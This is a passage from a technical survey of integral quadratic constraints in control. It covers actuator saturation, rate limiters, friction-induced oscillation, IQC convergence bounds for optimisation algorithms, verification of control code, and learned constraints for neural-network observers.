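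Many analyses use the dead zone, x − sat(x), which is the part of the command that the actuator doesn't deliver. It is zero for |x| ≤ 1 and has slope 1 beyond. Writing saturation as x minus the dead zone splits the loop into a linear loop without saturation and a correction that is zero for small signals. If the command stays within ±5, saturation lies in the sector [0.2, 1] and the dead zone in [0, 0.8]. Both sectors give the same quadratic inequality, so using the dead zone instead of saturation neither tightens nor loosens the sector bound.

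### A car suspension

Khalife and colleagues tested their fitted constraints on an active car suspension with a force limit of 100 newtons and one uncertain parameter. They looked for the smallest invariant ellipsoid, a set of states the system never leaves under the allowed disturbances. A smaller ellipsoid bounds the states more tightly.

They fitted saturation on [−5, 5] with one inequality for the flat part and one for the corner. These two, their mirror images and the value bound make five constraints. Because saturation is piecewise linear, they could verify the inequalities on the exact graph, without the polynomial approximation that tanh needs. They also proved the inequalities in Rocq, a proof assistant.

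The comparison followed *Computation of invariant sets for discrete-time uncertain systems* (2023), which describes the uncertain part of a system by quadratic constraints that hold at every time step. It used a sector bound on the dead zone, tightened for the range of the command. The ellipsoid from the five constraints lies inside the one from the sector bound:

| −log det | Five constraints | Tightened sector |
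|---|---|---|
| augmented state | 30.95 | 41.73 |
| projection | 9.71 | 14.60 |

If the ellipsoid is the set where xᵀPx ≤ 1, −log det(P) is twice the logarithm of its volume plus a constant. The constant depends on the units of the states, so only differences between values of −log det(P) matter. Khalife and colleagues don't define the matrix, but under this usual convention the first ellipsoid has about 1/219 of the volume of the second. For the projections, which leave out the additional variables, the ratio is about 1/11.5. If the projections have the four dimensions shown in the plots, the axes of the first are on average 46% shorter than those of the second.

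The fitted shapes may not explain this improvement. Suppose that flipping the sign of every signal leaves the problem unchanged, as is common for an ellipsoid centred at zero. Flipping the signs in a proof then gives a second proof, with the multipliers of mirror-image constraints swapped. Averaging the two proofs gives each mirror-image pair equal multipliers, so their linear terms cancel. The two offset sectors above then add up to 2y(x − y), which is just the sector bound.

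The fitted constraints also reduce to simpler ones. Subtracting 1 − y², multiplied by the constant term, from any valid inequality on [−5, 5] without linear terms leaves a purely quadratic remainder that is nonnegative throughout the sector [0.2, 1]. Since the S-procedure is exact for one constraint, this remainder is a nonnegative multiple of the local sector bound plus squares. In a symmetric problem, anything that can be proved with the five constraints can therefore be proved with the local sector and the value bound together. The improvement must come from the value bound, which the comparison method apparently lacks, or from a difference in the assumed range.

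### Saturation with memory

Scherer (2023), in *Robust Exponential Stability and Invariance Guarantees with General Dynamic O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, applies multipliers with memory to linear systems with saturation. The difficulty is that an invariant set needs a bound at every step, but the running sum of a soft IQC can be negative. Scherer adds a terminal cost, which is a quadratic function of what the filter has stored at the last step. For the one-step soft constraint, with uₖ = vₖ − wₖ, a suitable terminal cost is uₙwₙ:

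Σₖ₌₀ⁿ uₖ₋₁(wₖ₋₁ − wₖ) + uₙwₙ ≥ 0 for every n.

In the earlier tanh example, the sum after two steps was −0.011 and the terminal cost was 0.182. A step-by-step proof can then bound V minus the terminal cost. If this difference is positive definite, its level sets confine the state.

Actuators often have to hold a constant nonzero command, which makes the saturation asymmetric about the resting point. Heath and colleagues studied this case in the loop used earlier to introduce IQCs, with saturation in place of tanh and a constant r added to the saturation's input. Using their multipliers for nearly odd functions, they proved that the loop settles for |r| below 1.295. The loop has a three-step cycle at |r| = 1.55, so the bound cannot be raised beyond that value. In simulation, the loop settled for r = −1 and cycled for r = 2.1.

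A rate limiter restricts how fast an actuator can move. If the actuator's position is u and its target is v, u changes at the rate sat(v − u), where sat limits the speed to 1. An actuator that starts 100 units away needs at least 100 time units to arrive, so no single exponential convergence rate holds for all starting points. Saturation combined with an integrator is also unbounded as a map between finite-energy signals, so the standard IQC theorem does not apply.

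In a 1997 sequel to their IQC paper, Megretski and Rantzer solved this by treating the position plus its rate of change as the output. The map from v to this output has a gain of at most √2. For a simplified aircraft control loop with a controller gain of 40, they proved stability and showed that the error's size (the square root of its energy) is at most 6.74 times the disturbance's. At a gain of 80, the loop was unstable in simulation. The √2 bound also gives an IQC that holds for saturation but not for the dead zone, so it depends on more than a function's oddness and slopes.

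The same work shows how loose such bounds can be. It considers a saturated loop driven by a sine wave and proves that, for periods between 0.8 and 4.5, every solution approaches a single periodic motion with the same period as the sine wave. At frequency 3, the proof bounds the output's amplitude at 4.66 times the input's. In simulation, the ratio was 1.53 for an input of amplitude 2 and 3.33 for very large inputs. For the component at three times the input frequency, the bound was 0.95, while simulation gave 0.18 for an input of amplitude 2.

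### Friction that sticks

Friction can make a position controller oscillate. Suppose a PID controller moves a mass toward a target by applying a force that is the sum of three terms, based on the position error, its integral and its rate of change. If the mass sticks just short of the target, the integral term keeps growing until the force breaks the mass loose. The mass then overshoots, sticks on the other side, and the process repeats.

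Rantzer (2001), in *Friction Analysis Based on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derived a condition that rules this out. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), from Lund University, give the details. Scale the forces so that sliding friction is at least 1, and let v be the velocity and w the friction force:

- for v > 0, w is between 1 and 1 + δ;
- for v < 0, w is between −1 − δ and −1;
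- for v = 0, w can be anything between −1 − δ and 1 + δ.

The force can fall from 1 + δ to 1 as the mass speeds up, so friction is not quite monotone and the ordinary Zames–Falb theorem doesn't apply. The remedy is to restrict the filter. If h is its weighting function, then

∫ v(t)[w(t) + (h∗w)(t)] dt ≥ 0 whenever (1 + δ)∫|h(t)| dt ≤ 1,

where h∗w is the force averaged over past and future times with the weights h. For a monotone odd function, the weights may add up to 1 in absolute value, and here they may add up to only 1/(1 + δ).

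The proof bounds the two terms of the integrand. Friction always opposes the motion with a force of at least 1, so vw ≥ |v|. The force never exceeds 1 + δ, so the filtered force never exceeds 1, and v(h∗w) ≥ −|v|. The integrand is therefore nonnegative at every moment. This proof relies on the upper bound on the force, although the classical IQC framework has no way to use the bound on tanh's values. It also needs the lower limit on the sliding force, which tanh does not satisfy near zero.

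To stop the oscillation, the controller can use a leaky integrator, which gradually forgets old errors at a rate ε. The rest of the loop, from friction force to velocity, has the form

G(s) = s(s + ε)/((Ts + 1)(s² + 2ζω₀s + ω₀²)),

and a suitable h gives a proof whenever ε > δ/T. For example, let T = 2 seconds, ω₀ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, and suppose that breaking loose takes up to 10% more force than sliding. Then any leak above 0.05 per second is enough. Passivity, the older argument that uses only vw ≥ 0, needs a leak of at least 1/(T + 2ζ/ω₀) = 0.33 per second in this loop. A smaller leak is preferable because a leaky integrator no longer removes constant errors completely.

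The theorem in the slides requires a strict inequality at every frequency, but G is zero at frequency zero, so a complete proof needs an extra argument there. The friction force's jump at zero velocity causes another problem, because a tiny velocity can produce the full force. According to Heath and colleagues, Rantzer's model replaces the jump with a steep line. Megretski and Rantzer keep such jumps and put the friction law inside an auxiliary feedback loop whose gain is bounded.

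### Optimisation algorithms

The nonlinear component can also be the gradient of a function that an algorithm minimises. A function of one variable is convex when its derivative never decreases, and tanh is the derivative of the convex function ln cosh(x). Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, treat an algorithm as a linear system in a feedback loop with the gradient, and use small semidefinite programs to bound how fast it converges.

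Gradient descent repeats the step xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αg, where g is the gradient of f at xₖ. Suppose the slopes of the gradient lie between m > 0 and L, and let x\* be the minimum, where the gradient is zero. With e = xₖ − x\*, the offset sector at x\* is

(g − me)·(Le − g) ≥ 0.

For a function of several variables, g and e are vectors and the inequality still holds. With the step size α = 2/(L + m), the proof is one identity:

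‖xₖ₊₁ − x\*‖² = ρ²‖e‖² − α²(g − me)·(Le − g), where ρ = (L − m)/(L + m).

The last term never increases the distance, so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most ρ. For m = 1 and L = 25, ρ is 0.923, and 87 steps reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. The bound is tight because the distance shrinks at exactly this rate for f(x) = x²/2.

This proof does not use oddness or boundedness. A gradient is generally not odd, and here it grows at least linearly. The proof also does not need the same scalar function in every coordinate, since one gradient component can depend on all the variables.

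Algorithms that reuse earlier points need more than the sector. The heavy-ball method adds a fraction β of the previous step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αg + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

For m = 1 and L = 25, the best choice for quadratic functions is α = 1/9 and β = 4/9, which shrinks the distance by about a third per step in the long run. However, the gradient x + 24 min(x, 1) also has slopes between 1 and 25, and on it the method can cycle through 0.579, −1.615 and 1.896 forever. No sound analysis can therefore prove convergence for the whole class with this tuning. The function min(x, 1) is the mirror image of max(v, −1), which caused the three-step cycle in the earlier control loop.

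For algorithms with memory, constraints can link gradients at different steps. The one-step constraint came from comparing a convex function with its tangents, and this argument works in any number of dimensions. To prove a rate ρ, Boczar and colleagues multiply the k-th term of the constraint by ρ⁻²ᵏ, which gives later steps more weight. The matrix inequality is not jointly linear in ρ² and P, so they fix ρ, solve the program, and use bisection to find the smallest ρ that works. Lessard and colleagues computed bounds for gradient descent, the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's accelerated method. They also used the technique to search for new algorithms.

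### Proofs about control software

A stability proof usually concerns equations, but the controller runs as a program, which rounds numbers and may contain mistakes. In deductive verification, the programmer annotates the code with statements about what must hold at given points, and a tool turns them into formulas for an automatic prover. Khalife and colleagues point out that quadratic constraints can serve as these annotations. In a 2025 conference paper, three of them combined IQCs with ghost code, which is extra code that exists only for the proof.

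A small example is a program that replaces x by 1.2x − sat(x) at every step. To prove that |x| never exceeds 4, the annotation is x² ≤ 16 before and after each step. For |x| ≤ 4, saturation lies in the sector [¼, 1], so the function that computes w = sat(x) can guarantee (w − x/4)(x − w) ≥ 0. The identity for the one-state tanh loop then gives

(1.2x − w)² ≤ 0.96x² ≤ 15.36.

A semidefinite program can supply the multipliers in advance, so the prover doesn't have to find them. The gap between 15.36 and 16 is also easily large enough to absorb rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Khalife and colleagues don't account for such errors when verifying their fitted constraints, and leave that to future work.

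### Learning the constraint itself

*Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) does use learning, and its training also chooses the constraint. The paper considers an observer, which estimates the state of a system from incomplete measurements. Part of the system is unknown, so a neural network learns it from data. The network's architecture ensures that it satisfies a prescribed incremental constraint whatever its weights are.

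Earlier methods fixed this constraint before training. A strict constraint can prevent the network from fitting the data, and a loose one slows the certified convergence. Virdis and colleagues first solve a set of semidefinite programs. Each solution is a certificate, which consists of a constraint, an observer gain and a proof that they work together. Training then adjusts a weighted average of these certificates along with the network's weights. For a fixed convergence rate, the matrix inequality in these programs is linear in the certificate, so every weighted average satisfies it at the slowest rate in the set.

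The learned constraint therefore provides a guarantee even if training stops early or goes badly. Two copies of the observer that receive the same measurements but start from different estimates approach each other at the certified rate. The estimates can still be wrong, because the final error depends on how well the network matches the unknown part of the system, and the certificate doesn't bound that mismatch.

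Certified convergence can also be very slow. The experiment used a two-state linear system with an unknown tanh term, and the set of certificates included a rate of 1, at which the squared distance between two estimates need not shrink. Training with general quadratic constraints settled at a rate of 0.994 per step, so the certified bound on the distance takes about 230 steps to halve. A designer who needs faster convergence can exclude the slow certificates from the set.

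The choice of constraint had a large effect on accuracy. When the constraints only limited the network's Lipschitz constant, the certificates allowed a constant of at most 0.155, but the unknown term had slopes of up to 0.7 in absolute value. The average estimation error was 0.052. General quadratic constraints, which can allow different slopes in different directions, reduced the error to 0.0019. Networks with these constraints also fitted the unknown term better than an ordinary unconstrained tanh network, but the ordinary network fitted better when the unknown term had small slopes.
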